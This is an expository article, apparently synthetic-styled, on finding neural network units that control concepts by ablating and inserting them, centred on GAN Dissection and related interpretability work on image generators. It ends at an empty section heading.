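# Finding the neurons that control a concept by switching them on and off, from GAN Dissection to language models

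## Background: units, concepts and interventions

A neural network trained on photographs of churches can generate new pictures of churches, many of them with trees. *Visualizing and Understanding Generative Adversarial Networks* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues) identified a component in one such network, number 157 in its layer, whose output is high roughly where a tree will appear. The component may cause the tree, or it may only be correlated with it, as wet pavements are with open umbrellas. A direct test is to force the component off and generate the same picture again to see whether the tree disappears, then force the component on somewhere else to see whether a tree appears there. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) turned this test into a systematic method for image generators, and researchers have since applied it to language models.

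### Units, activations and the generator

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer using weights set during training, then applies a simple nonlinear function. A unit is one component of a layer, and its activation is the number, or grid of numbers, that it outputs for a given input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit broadly as any smaller part of a network that can have its own meaning, the simplest being a single neuron or channel. Here, the units are neurons in language models and channels in image generators. A channel applies one small learned filter at every position of a grid, so its activation is also a grid, called a feature map, and a high value at the top left of the map affects the top left of the picture.

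The church network is the generator of a GAN, or generative adversarial network. During training, the generator produces images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and each improves in response to the other. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes generators that start from a vector of 512 random numbers and pass it through 15 convolutional layers. The earliest layers each have 512 feature maps of 4 by 4 cells, and the resolution doubles from one group of layers to the next. Layer 4, which contains the tree unit, has 512 maps of 8 by 8 cells, and each cell corresponds to a patch of the final image 32 pixels across. Later layers have fewer maps at higher resolution. The fourteenth has 32 maps of 256 by 256 cells, and the fifteenth converts these into the image's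 red, green and blue channels. The same random vector always gives the same image, so an experimenter can change one unit, run the generator again on the same vector and attribute every difference to that change.

Unit 157 is in a generator, so it is not a tree detector, though that name might fit in a network that classifies photographs. As Bau and colleagues point out, the unit activates before the image exists, so there is no tree yet to detect. The unit is part of the computation that produces the image, but this alone does not show whether it contributes to the tree.

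A concept is a property that people recognise in a network's input or output, such as trees in a picture or a fact in a sentence. The generator in *GAN Dissection* is trained without concept labels. The list of concepts comes from a separate segmentation network, which marks the pixels of a picture that belong to each of 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials.

### Observing a value and setting it

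The later layers compute the picture only from a layer's activations, so those activations together must contain the information that a tree will appear. It is therefore unsurprising that some unit correlates with trees, and Bau and colleagues warn that a highly correlated unit "might not actually cause" the object.

For example, suppose an early unit determines whether a picture will have a tree, and feeds two later units, A and B. The layers after them ignore A and use B to draw the tree. Both A and B are high in every picture with a tree and low in every picture without one, so observing them can't show which one the later layers use. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe the same problem in a language model. The activations at some layer may predict very well whether the model will refuse a request, even though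 a different concept, encoded in earlier layers, causes both the activations and the refusal.

Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, uses different notation for observing a variable's value and setting it. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among the cases where X happens to have the value x. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone sets X to x in every case. In a model with one equation for each variable, do(x) replaces the equation that determines X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged.

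For the made-up generator, P(tree | A high) is 1 and P(tree | A low) is 0, a perfect correlation. But setting A has no effect on the early unit or on B, so P(tree | do(A high)) and P(tree | do(A low)) are both 0.4. Pearl gives the difference in average outcome between two set values as a common measure of effect. That difference is 0 for A and 1 for B.

Much of Pearl's survey is about cases where investigators can't set a variable themselves, as often happens in epidemiology, and must infer its effects from observations and assumptions about what causes what. Anyone with a neural network's weights can do the experiment directly, using a few lines of code to overwrite an activation and then run the rest of the network.

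According to Joshi and colleagues, an intervention supports only a claim about how a particular edit changed a particular measured outcome on the inputs tested. It does not establish that the edited part is *the* mechanism for the behaviour, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of input.

### Necessary and sufficient

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a value meant to remove its contribution, most simply zero. Insertion forces the unit to a high value to see whether the concept appears. An experimenter can apply either intervention to the whole feature map or only to chosen cells, for example to remove the trees from one corner of a picture or try to add one there.

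The two operations test different claims. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, calls a component necessary for a behaviour if removing the component makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Neither property implies the other. If two units can each produce a tree on their own, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, because removing one changes little. If the tree appears only when both have high activations, each is necessary but not sufficient. Someone who runs only ablations will miss the first pair.

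Insertion in generators is also a weaker test than the survey's definition, because all the other units keep running. It shows that the forced units are enough given everything else in that picture. In *On the Units of GANs*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues forced the same 20 door units on at different places, and doors appeared on buildings but not in trees or in the sky. Evidence of necessity is also limited. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units most specific to trees, tree pixels in 10,000 generated church scenes fell by 53.3%, so those units are important to trees but not indispensable. In a kitchen generator, they found a unit that predicts large windows with 78.2% accuracy but stays inactive in some pictures that have them, so other units can presumably make windows too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that ablation suggests necessity on a distribution of inputs, and that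 forcing a feature up suggests sufficiency in a context.

Neuroscientists have disagreed over the terms "necessary" and "sufficient". According to The Transmitter, Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara proposed "indispensable and inducing" as a more accurate description of what such experiments can show. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, replied that geneticists have long used "necessary and sufficient" as shorthand for the results of different kinds of experiment, and that the objection relies on the phrase's narrower meaning in formal logic. The geneticists' meaning is the one that fits experiments on networks.

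### Lesions in brains and in a microchip

This reasoning is much older than neural networks. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) traces it from Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke, who linked specific impairments to local brain damage in the nineteenth century, to Brenda Milner's study of the patient H.M., who had severe trouble forming new memories after surgeons removed most of his hippocampus. Damage gives causal evidence that a brain scan does not, but the brain can adjust to the damage. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes a songbird in which silencing one forebrain region disrupted behaviour only because it disturbed a second area downstream. The behaviour returned once that area had readjusted its activity. Genon and colleagues report that investigators had to give up the hope of using lesions to identify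 the regions necessary for a task and scans to identify the sufficient ones. Different neural systems can produce the same behaviour, and for a given behaviour "there may be no necessary and sufficient brain area".

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the lesion method on a system that engineers understand completely. They took a simulation, accurate to the single transistor, of the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of an early Atari games console. Three games served as its behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time and recorded whether each game still got as far as drawing its first frame. The loss of 1,565 transistors made no difference to any game, while 1,560 stopped all three, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped exactly one. (The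 counts add up to one transistor too many.)

Those 186 transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary numbers, and have no special tie to any game. An investigator who knew nothing about chips might still conclude that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors, a finding Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". Correlations were also misleading. The switching rate of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that none of the five they display is directly related to brightness.

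Donkey Kong does fail to start with that transistor disabled, so the causal claim is true. The mistake is to infer that the transistor is specifically for Donkey Kong. With only three games and a yes-or-no outcome, the experiment could not distinguish a transistor that serves one game from one that serves an operation only that game needed. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the lesions would have been more meaningful if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was executing. This problem is easier to address in image generators, because an experimenter can check whether the buildings stay when the trees are removed. Jonas and Kording also write of removing transistors, but their simulation forced each transistor's input high, which left it permanently on. That is closer to insertion than to ablation, and forcing the transistors off might well have produced a different list.

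### Four assumptions

To get from "the trees went when these units went" to "these units control trees", an investigator has to assume four things.

1. Few units carry the concept. *GAN Dissection* looks for a split of each layer into a small set of units on which the object mainly depends and a remainder to which it is insensitive. Nothing guarantees that such a split exists. The information about trees must be somewhere in the layer, but a network could spread it thinly over hundreds of units, and then ablating any 20 would do little.

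2. The forced value is a fair "off". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to a model, with no reason to count as neutral. Take a unit whose activation stays near 5 on every input, trees or no trees. Setting it to zero deprives the later layers of something they always receive, and the resulting damage may look like a loss of trees. A forced "on" value carries a similar risk, since either operation can put the network into a state that no ordinary input produces.

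3. The rest of the network does not change its contribution. Ablation leaves all the weights alone, so in Pearl's terms the other equations are intact. The other activations are not. Every later unit that takes input from the ablated one now computes on altered numbers, and its new output may partly make up for the loss, in which case the measured effect understates what the unit normally does. Something comparable happens in living brains: *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* cites an experiment in which silencing a small group of hippocampal cells caused other, previously quiet cells to become active.

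4. The output measure captures the concept. In *GAN Dissection* "fewer trees" means fewer pixels that the segmentation network labels as tree, and that network can err on pictures unlike those in its own training set. With an older and less realistic bedroom generator, Bau and colleagues found that it matched units to sky, ground and buildings. It also has no label for some things that people see at once. One unit in a living-room generator consistently produced white bars along the top and bottom of the picture, and the segmentation network could not put a name to it.

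## How GAN Dissection finds the units that control an object

The algorithm first splits the generator in two at a chosen layer. The layers up to the split turn the random input vector z into r = h(z), the full stack of feature maps at that layer. The remaining layers turn r into the finished picture, x = f(r). In layer 4 of the church generator, r contains 32,768 numbers.

In this notation, the assumption that few units carry a concept takes an exact form. Let c be an object class such as trees, P a set of cells in the feature maps, U a set of units, and Ū all the other units in the layer. Bau and colleagues look for a U that splits the activations at P into two parts,

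r(P) = (r(U, P), r(Ū, P)),

so that the appearance of c at P depends mainly on the first part and hardly at all on the second. Any list of units splits a layer in two, so the equation alone is trivial. The real claim is the one about dependence, and the same U has to work in every picture the generator makes.

Some layers are better places to look for these units than others. In a living-room generator, Bau and colleagues found almost no units in the first layer that matched objects, apart from two that tended to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units that matched objects and their parts, and from layer 10 onwards the units matched materials, edges and colours. A search in layer 1 or layer 12 would probably find no small U for sofas, even though every layer determines whether the picture contains a sofa.

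### Matching units to objects

The first stage, called dissection, adapts a procedure that *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) applied to image classifiers, and involves no interventions. *Network Dissection* merged several datasets of labelled pictures, many with outlines around each object, part or material, and scored every unit in a classifier against 1,197 concepts. The score treats the areas where a unit's activation is high as a rough prediction of where the concept appears in the picture.

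Nobody has outlined the objects in a picture that a generator has only just produced, so *GAN Dissection* leaves that job to the segmentation network. For each class c, this network yields a mask s_c(x), which is 1 at the pixels it labels as c and 0 elsewhere. Bau and colleagues enlarge the unit's feature map to the size of the picture and mark every pixel where the enlarged map exceeds a threshold t. This gives a second mask of ones and zeros, and they compare the two using intersection over union:

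IoU = (average number of pixels in both masks) / (average number of pixels in at least one mask)

The averages are taken across many generated pictures. An IoU of 1 means that the masks coincide, and 0 means that they never overlap. Two regions of equal size that share half their area score only 1/3, so middling scores indicate more overlap than they seem to. Unit 65 in layer 3 of a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables across 1,000 pictures, which Bau and colleagues consider high because the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. A sofa unit in layer 4 of the living-room generator scored 0.29.

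These scores depend heavily on the threshold. *Network Dissection* gave each unit one threshold for all concepts, the level that its activation exceeds at 0.5% of positions in the dataset. This limits the score for common concepts. If trees cover 10% of the pixels and the unit's mask covers 0.5%, the overlap is at most 0.5% and the union is at least 10%, so the IoU is at most 0.05, however closely the unit follows the trees.

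*GAN Dissection* instead fits a separate threshold for each pair of unit and class by maximising the information quality ratio, I/H. For the class "tree", the joint entropy H is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a randomly chosen pixel is in the unit's mask and whether it is in the tree mask. The mutual information I is the part of that uncertainty that the two answers share, so it is zero if knowing one answer doesn't help in guessing the other. The ratio runs from 0, when the masks are unrelated, to 1, when either mask determines the other.

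Suppose trees cover 10% of the pixels, and consider three possible thresholds for one unit. The numbers are made up.

| Threshold | Pixels in the unit's mask | Pixels in both masks | I/H | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2% | 2% | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Middle | 10% | 7% | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Low | 30% | 9.5% | 0.13 | 0.31 |

The high threshold marks only trees but misses four fifths of them, while the low one catches nearly all the trees but also marks a lot of sky and wall. The ratio is highest at the middle threshold, which here also gives the best overlap. Bau and colleagues fit t on a separate set of pictures so the fitting does not inflate the score.

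Each unit then takes the label of the class with which it has the highest IoU. A unit counts as a match only if its IoU is above 0.05 and it agrees with the segmentation on more than 75% of pixels. The second condition is weak for small objects, because if a class covers 10% of the pixels, an empty mask agrees on the other 90%. Bau and colleagues also add classes for the top, bottom, left and right half of each object, to catch units that specialise in parts.

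Many units can have the same label. Layer 4 of the living-room generator has 65 sofa units out of 512, and layer 3 of the dining-room generator has 31 units for tables and table parts. The labels alone don't show which of the 65 units to force off to remove a sofa.

Labelling units one by one makes sense only if concepts tend to line up with single units, which *Network Dissection* tested. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, replacing each unit with a weighted sum of the original units. A rotation loses no information, so a later layer could undo it and classify images exactly as before. If single units were no more meaningful than random mixtures, the rotated layer should have matched about as many concepts as the original, but it matched 80% fewer.

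In that classifier, single units are a better place to look for concepts than random directions, but the size of this advantage varies between networks. Adding batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, made AlexNet slightly more accurate but left it with noticeably fewer matches. The comparison also covers only random mixtures of units, so it doesn't rule out well-chosen ones. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* counts any weighted sum of neurons as a possible unit, as long as it outputs a single number for each input.

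### Checking the labels against people

Bau and colleagues compared the automatic labels with human ones for all 512 units in layer 4 of a generator of living-room images. They showed online workers the images that activated each unit most, with the active patches highlighted, and asked them to describe the patches in one or two words. Each unit received five to nine descriptions, for a total of 3,728. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker".

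Dissection gave a confident label, meaning an IoU above 0.05, to 154 of those 201 units. For 104 of them, the label was the same word that people had chosen. Most of the other 50 labels differed slightly in meaning, such as "ottoman" for "sofa", "curtain" for "window" or "painting" for "picture". When a second group of workers judged the automatic labels, a majority accepted 149 of the 154.

In the five rejected cases, the workers had seen only the 20 pictures with the highest activations, while the algorithm had scored 1,000. Unit 118 looks like a sofa unit in its top 20 pictures but more often matches ceilings across all 1,000. The workers weren't necessarily right about it, because a unit's highest activations may not represent what it usually does, and ablating it changes every picture, including those where it matches ceilings.

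The other 47 of the 201 units had a clear meaning for people but no confident automatic label. Some had no such label because the segmentation network had no class for the pattern, such as white bars at the top and bottom of the picture. *Network Dissection* had a similar problem. Its raters accepted 71% of automatic labels for the last layer of AlexNet but only 37% for the first, where the list of concepts had too few colours and textures. They accepted 91% of the labels people wrote for the last layer and 82% for the first. A human annotator described one unit as "horizontal lines", while the algorithm labelled it "crosswalk".

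The comparison starts from units that people could name, so it measures how often dissection misses or mislabels those units, but not how often it makes the opposite error of confidently labeling one of the 311 units that people did not describe consistently.

The segmentation network's outlines are also imperfect. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues report that the network's mean IoU against human outlines is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. These are averages over hundreds of classes, many of them rare, so the network may well do better on common ones such as trees and sofas. A unit's IoU measures agreement with the network's outlines, so errors in those outlines can raise or lower the score.

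Units in the older bedroom generator had matched sky, ground and buildings, so Bau and colleagues filtered the units by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how much a set of generated pictures differs from real photographs. They generated 200,000 pictures, took the 10,000 that activated a given unit most, and computed the FID between these and 50,000 real photographs. Ignoring every unit with an FID of 55 or more removed the spurious labels. The right cut-off depends on the kind of scene, so each generator needs its own.

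### Forcing a set of units off and on

None of this shows which units cause an object, so the second stage intervenes. Bau and colleagues compare two edited versions of the same picture:

x_a = f(r with the units in U set to 0 at P)

x_i = f(r with the units in U set to k at P)

The first is an ablation and the second is an insertion. Everything else in r keeps its original value, including the activations of U's units at cells outside P.

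The constant k has one component for each unit, and its components differ for each class. For trees, a unit's component is its average activation across cells, weighted by how much of each cell's patch of the picture is tree. Suppose the unit has an activation of 6 at a cell fully covered by trees, 4 at a cell half covered, and 1 at a cell with none. Its component of k is (1 × 6 + 0.5 × 4) / 1.5, or about 5.3. Setting all 512 units at a cell to their components of k tends to produce the object strongly. The next step is to find a small subset of units that has the same effect.

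The average activations in k may not occur in any picture the generator makes. If a unit's activation is 10 on pines and 0 on oaks, and the two are equally common, its component of k is 5, which matches neither tree. Even when each component is an ordinary value for its unit, the 20 together may form a combination that the generator never produces, alongside 492 other units whose activations still fit a patch of wall. A successful insertion is evidence that the later layers respond to that input by drawing a tree, but it is weaker evidence that trees normally arise this way.

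The average causal effect, or ACE, of U on class c is the difference between the two edited versions:

ACE = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

E is the average over random input vectors and locations, so each term is the fraction of the tested area that the segmentation network labels as c. Bau and colleagues divide by E[s_c(x)], the fraction in unedited pictures, because otherwise rare objects would always seem to have weak causes.

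For example, suppose trees cover 10% of the pixels in ordinary pictures, 25% with the units forced on and 3% with them forced off. The raw ACE is 0.25 − 0.03 = 0.22, and the normalised ACE is 0.22 / 0.10 = 2.2, so the difference between on and off is 2.2 times the area trees usually cover. Suppose doors cover 1% of the pixels ordinarily, 3% with a set of door units forced on and 0.4% with them forced off. The raw ACE is 0.026, about an eighth of the figure for trees, but the normalised ACE is 2.6, so the door units have the larger effect relative to how common each object is.

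*On the Units of GANs*, a short summary by Bau and colleagues, gives the same difference as the ICLR 2019 version of *GAN Dissection*, but omits the normalisation and writes the constant as c instead of k. The two papers also report different scores for the experiment in which ablation repairs faulty pictures, and the ICLR scores are later.

A single ACE combines the effects of inserting and ablating a set of units, and a set can have one effect without the other. Suppose trees cover 32% of the pixels when another set of units is on and 10% when it is off. The normalised ACE is again 2.2, but ablating this set removes no trees. The ACE alone therefore can't show that a set is necessary for an object, and it is better to look at insertion and ablation separately. Bau and colleagues do this in their ablation experiments, where they report the fraction of an object's pixels that disappears,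 although they also call that figure an average causal effect.

The definition also misses units that control an object through low activations. Suppose a unit prevents trees, and its activation is high over sky and walls but near 0 where there is a tree. Ablation sets the unit to 0, and insertion sets it to its component of k, which is also close to 0. Its ACE is therefore near zero even though it strongly controls trees. Dissection would miss it too, because its mask covers everything except the trees.

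### Searching for the set

Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so they looked for a set of units. There are about 4.3 × 10^35 ways to choose 20 units out of 512. At a million sets a second, trying them all would take more than 10^22 years.

Their solution is to replace the yes-or-no choice for each unit with a dial. A vector α has one coefficient for each of the layer's d units, and each coefficient lies between 0, which leaves the unit alone, and 1, which intervenes on it fully. At the chosen cells, partial ablation multiplies each activation by 1 − α, and partial insertion mixes the original activation with k:

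partial ablation: (1 − α) × r

partial insertion: α × k + (1 − α) × r

If a unit has r = 2, k = 5 and α = 0.4, partial ablation sets it to 1.2 and partial insertion sets it to 3.2. With α = 1, the two values are 0 and 5, as in the full interventions. A small change in one coefficient changes the ACE slightly, so gradient descent can adjust all 512 coefficients together instead of testing sets of units one after another.

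The quantity to minimise is

−ACE(α) + λ‖α‖,

where ‖α‖ is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients, and λ controls how much it counts. The first term rewards a large effect and the second discourages intervening on more units than necessary. After each step, the procedure moves any coefficient that has strayed outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end.

An L2 penalty shrinks coefficients, but hundreds of units that add only slightly to the effect may keep small positive ones. Bau and colleagues therefore keep the 20 largest coefficients and set the rest to zero. The fixed number is a convention for comparing different objects and generators on equal terms. Under this rule, an object that depends on 60 units will look hard to remove, and one that depends on three will be assigned 17 units it doesn't need.

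To make the search practical, GAN Dissection starts each unit's coefficient at its IoU for the class divided by the highest IoU of any unit for that class, so the best-matching unit starts at 1. Gradient descent then improves the coefficients α in small steps, so it may settle on a good set of units near the starting point and never reach a better set made of units with low IoU.

The other choice is which locations to train on. In a church scene, most cells lie in sky, grass or trees, where no door would appear whatever values the units took, so training on them would mostly waste effort. Bau and colleagues draw half of the training cells from places where the object is present, to test removal, and half from places where it is absent but would appear if all 512 units were set to k, to test insertion. They use this selection only during the search. When they evaluate the finished set of units,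 they ablate it across the whole picture and insert it at cells drawn uniformly, so the easy training locations do not inflate the final result.

The segmentation network influences this stage more than it influences dissection. The search adjusts α to increase the number of pixels labelled as tree after insertion and reduce it after ablation, but it has no direct way to check that those pixels look like trees. A set of units that produced a green texture would score well if the network labelled the texture as tree. Edited pictures are also more likely than unedited ones to be unlike anything in the network's training set, and the FID filter does not help with this because it tests units on unedited pictures. The search can adjust only one coefficient per unit, which limits how much it can exploit such errors, but the safeguard is still for a person to look at the results.

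### Causal ranking and overlap ranking

Sorting the units by their final coefficients gives a causal ranking, which can differ from the ranking by IoU. Bau and colleagues compared the two rankings in the church generator by ablating more and more units from the top of each. Ablating units in the causal order affected trees more strongly, and the buildings stayed in place.

A made-up example with three units shows how ranking by IoU can differ from ranking by causal effect. Unit A follows trees closely, with an IoU of 0.30, but has no effect on the output of the later layers. Unit B has an IoU of 0.25, and the later layers use it to draw trees. Unit C is high only around the trunks and has an IoU of 0.10, but the generator can't draw a tree without it. The search starts with coefficients of 1, 0.83 and 0.33 for A, B and C. Intervening on A adds to the penalty without increasing the ACE, so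 its coefficient falls towards 0. The coefficients of B and C can rise because the increase in ACE outweighs the penalty. If only two units can be ablated, the IoU ranking selects A and B, while the causal ranking selects B and C.

IoU also scores each unit separately. Twenty units with high overlap may all carry much the same information about trees, while units that carry something else the drawing depends on rank lower. The search tests units in combination, so it can favour those that add to the effect of the others.

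Despite this advantage, Bau and colleagues dropped the search in their 2020 paper. They rank units by IoU alone, with each unit's threshold fixed at the value it exceeds at 1% of positions. To insert an object, they force the units to that threshold instead of to k. This method is simpler and needs no training. The 20 tree units whose removal roughly halved the tree pixels were chosen by this ranking, so some trees may have survived because of which units were chosen, not because of how widely the generator spreads trees across the layer. Because the threshold changed, IoU scores from the two papers are not comparable.

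The same 2020 paper ranks a classifier's units by effect more directly, removing each of the 512 units in one layer separately and recording how far accuracy falls. The network, VGG-16, sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene. One test was to distinguish ski resorts from everything else, where guessing would be right half the time. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training pictures and tested the removals on new ones. Removing the top four units, which matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, but accuracy across all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they kept only those 20 units and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%.

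Here, testing units one at a time found a set that was close to both necessary and sufficient, and the average results over all 365 scenes were similar. One-at-a-time testing relies on each important unit making some difference by itself, so it would miss two units that can each replace the other. The search over α can find such a pair because it can turn both units down at once.

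## What switching units on and off did to generated images

### Removing objects

One experiment used a generator trained on photographs of conference rooms. For each of five kinds of object, Bau and colleagues switched off the 20 top-ranked units out of 512 and measured what fraction of the object's pixels disappeared from 1,000 random pictures. Most of the people, curtains and windows disappeared. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser, but rarely disappeared completely.

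The result also depended on the scene. Bau and colleagues ablated 20 window units in each of five generators. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as the chairs in conference rooms. In some scenes the windows shrank, or paintings took their place. A window replaced by a painting counts as removed, so a high score does not mean the wall was left bare.

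Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned no alternative to it. Conference rooms almost always have chairs, and building codes require windows in bedrooms, so the training photographs include few conference rooms without chairs or bedrooms without windows. Curtains, however, appear in some conference rooms and not in others. A generator must represent that difference internally to reproduce it, and a small set of units could do so.

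Redundancy could also explain these results. An object that appears in nearly every picture may depend on more of the layer's units, so it would look hard to remove when only 20 can be ablated. The conference-room removals stop at that limit, and telling the two explanations apart would require going beyond it. If redundancy is the reason, ablating every unit that contributes to the chairs should remove them. If the generator never learned to generate a conference room without chairs, the chairs should remain, or the picture should stop looking like a conference room.

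Switching off the tree units in the church generator replaced the trees with walls and windows. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator had computed details of the building that don't appear in the unedited picture. The later layers may instead extend the surrounding wall into the gap once the tree activations are gone.

### Repairing faulty pictures

The same method can remove visual faults, or artifacts. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures, out of 1,000, that most activated each of the 512 units in layer 4, and flagged 20 units whose pictures had obvious faults. This took about ten minutes. Ablating those units lowered the FID, which measures how far generated pictures are from real photographs, from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. Online workers also compared edited pictures with the originals, giving 20,000 judgements on 1,000 pictures per method.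 They judged the edited picture more realistic 72.4% of the time when the flagged units were ablated, and 49.9% of the time, about chance, when random units were ablated.

Removing 20 random units did little harm to the generated pictures, so the improvement must come from the choice of units. However, Bau and colleagues computed the FID on 10,000 bad pictures that strongly activated the flagged units, and a typical picture would improve less.

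GAN Dissection also tried to find the artifact units automatically, with the same per-unit FID used to filter out spurious labels. The 20 units with the worst scores included 10 of the 20 that people had flagged. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one unit on average, so the score is informative, but it missed the other 10.

In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) examined why some faults remain after this treatment. In a church generator, the unit with the fifth-worst FID in layer 6 produced natural-looking pictures. They labelled 2,000 generated pictures as normal or faulty, trained a classifier on them, and used the regions that most influenced its decision as a mask of the fault. They then ranked units by their overlap with this mask instead of by FID. Ablating the 20 highest-ranked units removed some shadows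 that remained under the FID ranking, but neither method fixed holes in walls or a texture fault.

Tousi and colleagues found that the texture fault remained because several units contributed to it and neither top 20 included them all. Ablating 15 texture units picked by hand removed it. Ablating more units from the top of the ranking worked less well, because the trees and the church deteriorated while a stain in the corner was still shrinking. Their final method turned down 20% of the units in each layer up to layer 6, with the largest reductions for the worst units, and it gave a better FID than either single-layer method in all three generators they tested. *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?* (2022) also repairs images from StyleGAN2, a later generator, by ablating units across several early layers. Artifact units do affect artifacts, but 20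 units in one layer are often only part of the cause.

### Adding a door

To insert doors, Bau and colleagues chose a single cell in layer 4 of the church generator and set 20 door units there to the average values they have where doors appear. This added doors to five different buildings, each with a size, orientation, material and style that suited the building. Windows were the best places to add a door, and brick walls also worked. An existing door grew larger, and no door appeared in the sky or on trees. Bau and colleagues later repeated the test at every cell in 10,000 pictures and found the same pattern.

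The inserted values were identical every time, so the other activations in the layer must determine whether a door is wooden or arched, and whether one appears at all.

Bau and colleagues tracked the edit's effect through the later layers by measuring how much every channel changed. They divided each change by the channel's average magnitude, so that channels with large values would not dominate, and then averaged the results within each layer. The change was small in layer 4, grew from layer to layer, and peaked at layer 12. In layer 14, the last before the picture, the change was larger when the edited cell was near a building than when it was near trees or sky.

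Bau and colleagues describe this as later layers vetoing the door, but don't explain how. The trace shows how large the change is at each layer but doesn't identify which channels cancel it. Layers can produce this effect without any special mechanism. Suppose a later unit adds a door input and a wall input, subtracts 8, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the door input is forced to 5, the output is 3 on a wall where the wall input is 6. In the sky, where the wall input is 0, the sum is −3, so the output is 0, the same as before the edit.

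Calling a unit "the door unit" leaves out that these units work as a set, and produce doors only where the rest of the layer already contains a suitable building. An average causal effect hides this. Suppose buildings cover 40% of the cells, and insertion produces a door at 30% of those cells and nowhere else. The average is 12%, although the rate is 30% in buildings and zero in the sky.

### Where object units appear

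Most of these experiments use layer 4 because object units are most common in the middle layers. In a kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues found that the variety of matched objects and parts peaked at layer 5, with 19 units matching whole objects and 41 matching parts. In the classifier they studied, the last convolutional layer had the most object classes. This difference is expected, since a classifier builds up from edges to objects, while a generator has to turn objects back into edges and colours before it can output pixels.

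Training also affects what a generator's units match. Bau and colleagues compared three versions of the same generator. The second gave the discriminator statistics about each batch of pictures, which helps it detect when the generator's output lacks variety. Its units matched over 40% more distinct objects, parts and materials. The third also normalised the activations at each position, and 19% more units matched a class. Picture quality improved along with these counts. In a bedroom generator, the number of object-matching units also rose during training. With only three versions, it's hard to say whether better generators need such units or the same changes happen to encourage both.

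These counts measure only overlap, so they don't show that a layer with more matching units offers more control. Tousi and colleagues provide some causal evidence about layers. Their correction gave the most realistic pictures when it stopped at layer 6, and the FID rose sharply when they extended it to layers 9 and 12.

### Changing weights instead of units

Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, found an object that unit ablation could not remove cleanly. A StyleGAN2 church generator sometimes produced text resembling the watermarks on stock photographs, in the middle of the picture or at the bottom. They marked the text in ten pictures, found the 60 units that correlated with it most, and ablated either the top 30 or all 60. They then counted visible watermarks in 1,000 pictures:

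| Edit | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| One change to a layer's weights | 0 | 0 |

Ablating 60 units also began to distort the rest of the picture. The units came from a correlation ranking, so the causal search might have found a better set.

The successful edit treats a layer as a memory. Let k be the activations at one cell of the previous layer, and v the pattern that the layer produces from them. Ignoring the nonlinear steps, v = Wk, where W is the matrix of weights. The aim is to change the output for one chosen input, k*, while disturbing the outputs for other inputs as little as possible. The least-squares solution is

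W₁ = W₀ + Λdᵀ, with d = C⁻¹k*.

C measures how the activations vary together across ordinary pictures, and Λ is a column of numbers that sets how much each output changes. For any other input k, the output changes by Λ(d · k). The edit therefore has a large effect on inputs that lie far along d and none on inputs at right angles to it.

Zeroing a single unit has the same form, except that d points along that one unit. Zeroing 30 units combines 30 such changes. The new edit uses a single direction, but every unit in the layer can contribute to it. Bau and colleagues took their example of the desired result from one picture where zeroing 30 units had removed a watermark. They expected the new edit to roughly approximate that ablation, but it worked better than the ablation on other pictures. Controlling separate units worked for the text in the middle but only partly for the text at the bottom,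 and a mixture of units was more precise than any number of separate units they tried.

Weight edits can also change a unit's effect on the image. In a kitchen generator, activating the window units adds windows and makes reflections appear on shiny tables elsewhere in the room. Using 15 pairs of scenes, Bau and colleagues found a one-direction change to a single layer's weights that reversed this effect, so that adding windows dimmed the reflections. The inserted window activations were the same as before, so their effect on the tables depended on weights elsewhere in the network.

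### Single-channel controls in StyleGAN2

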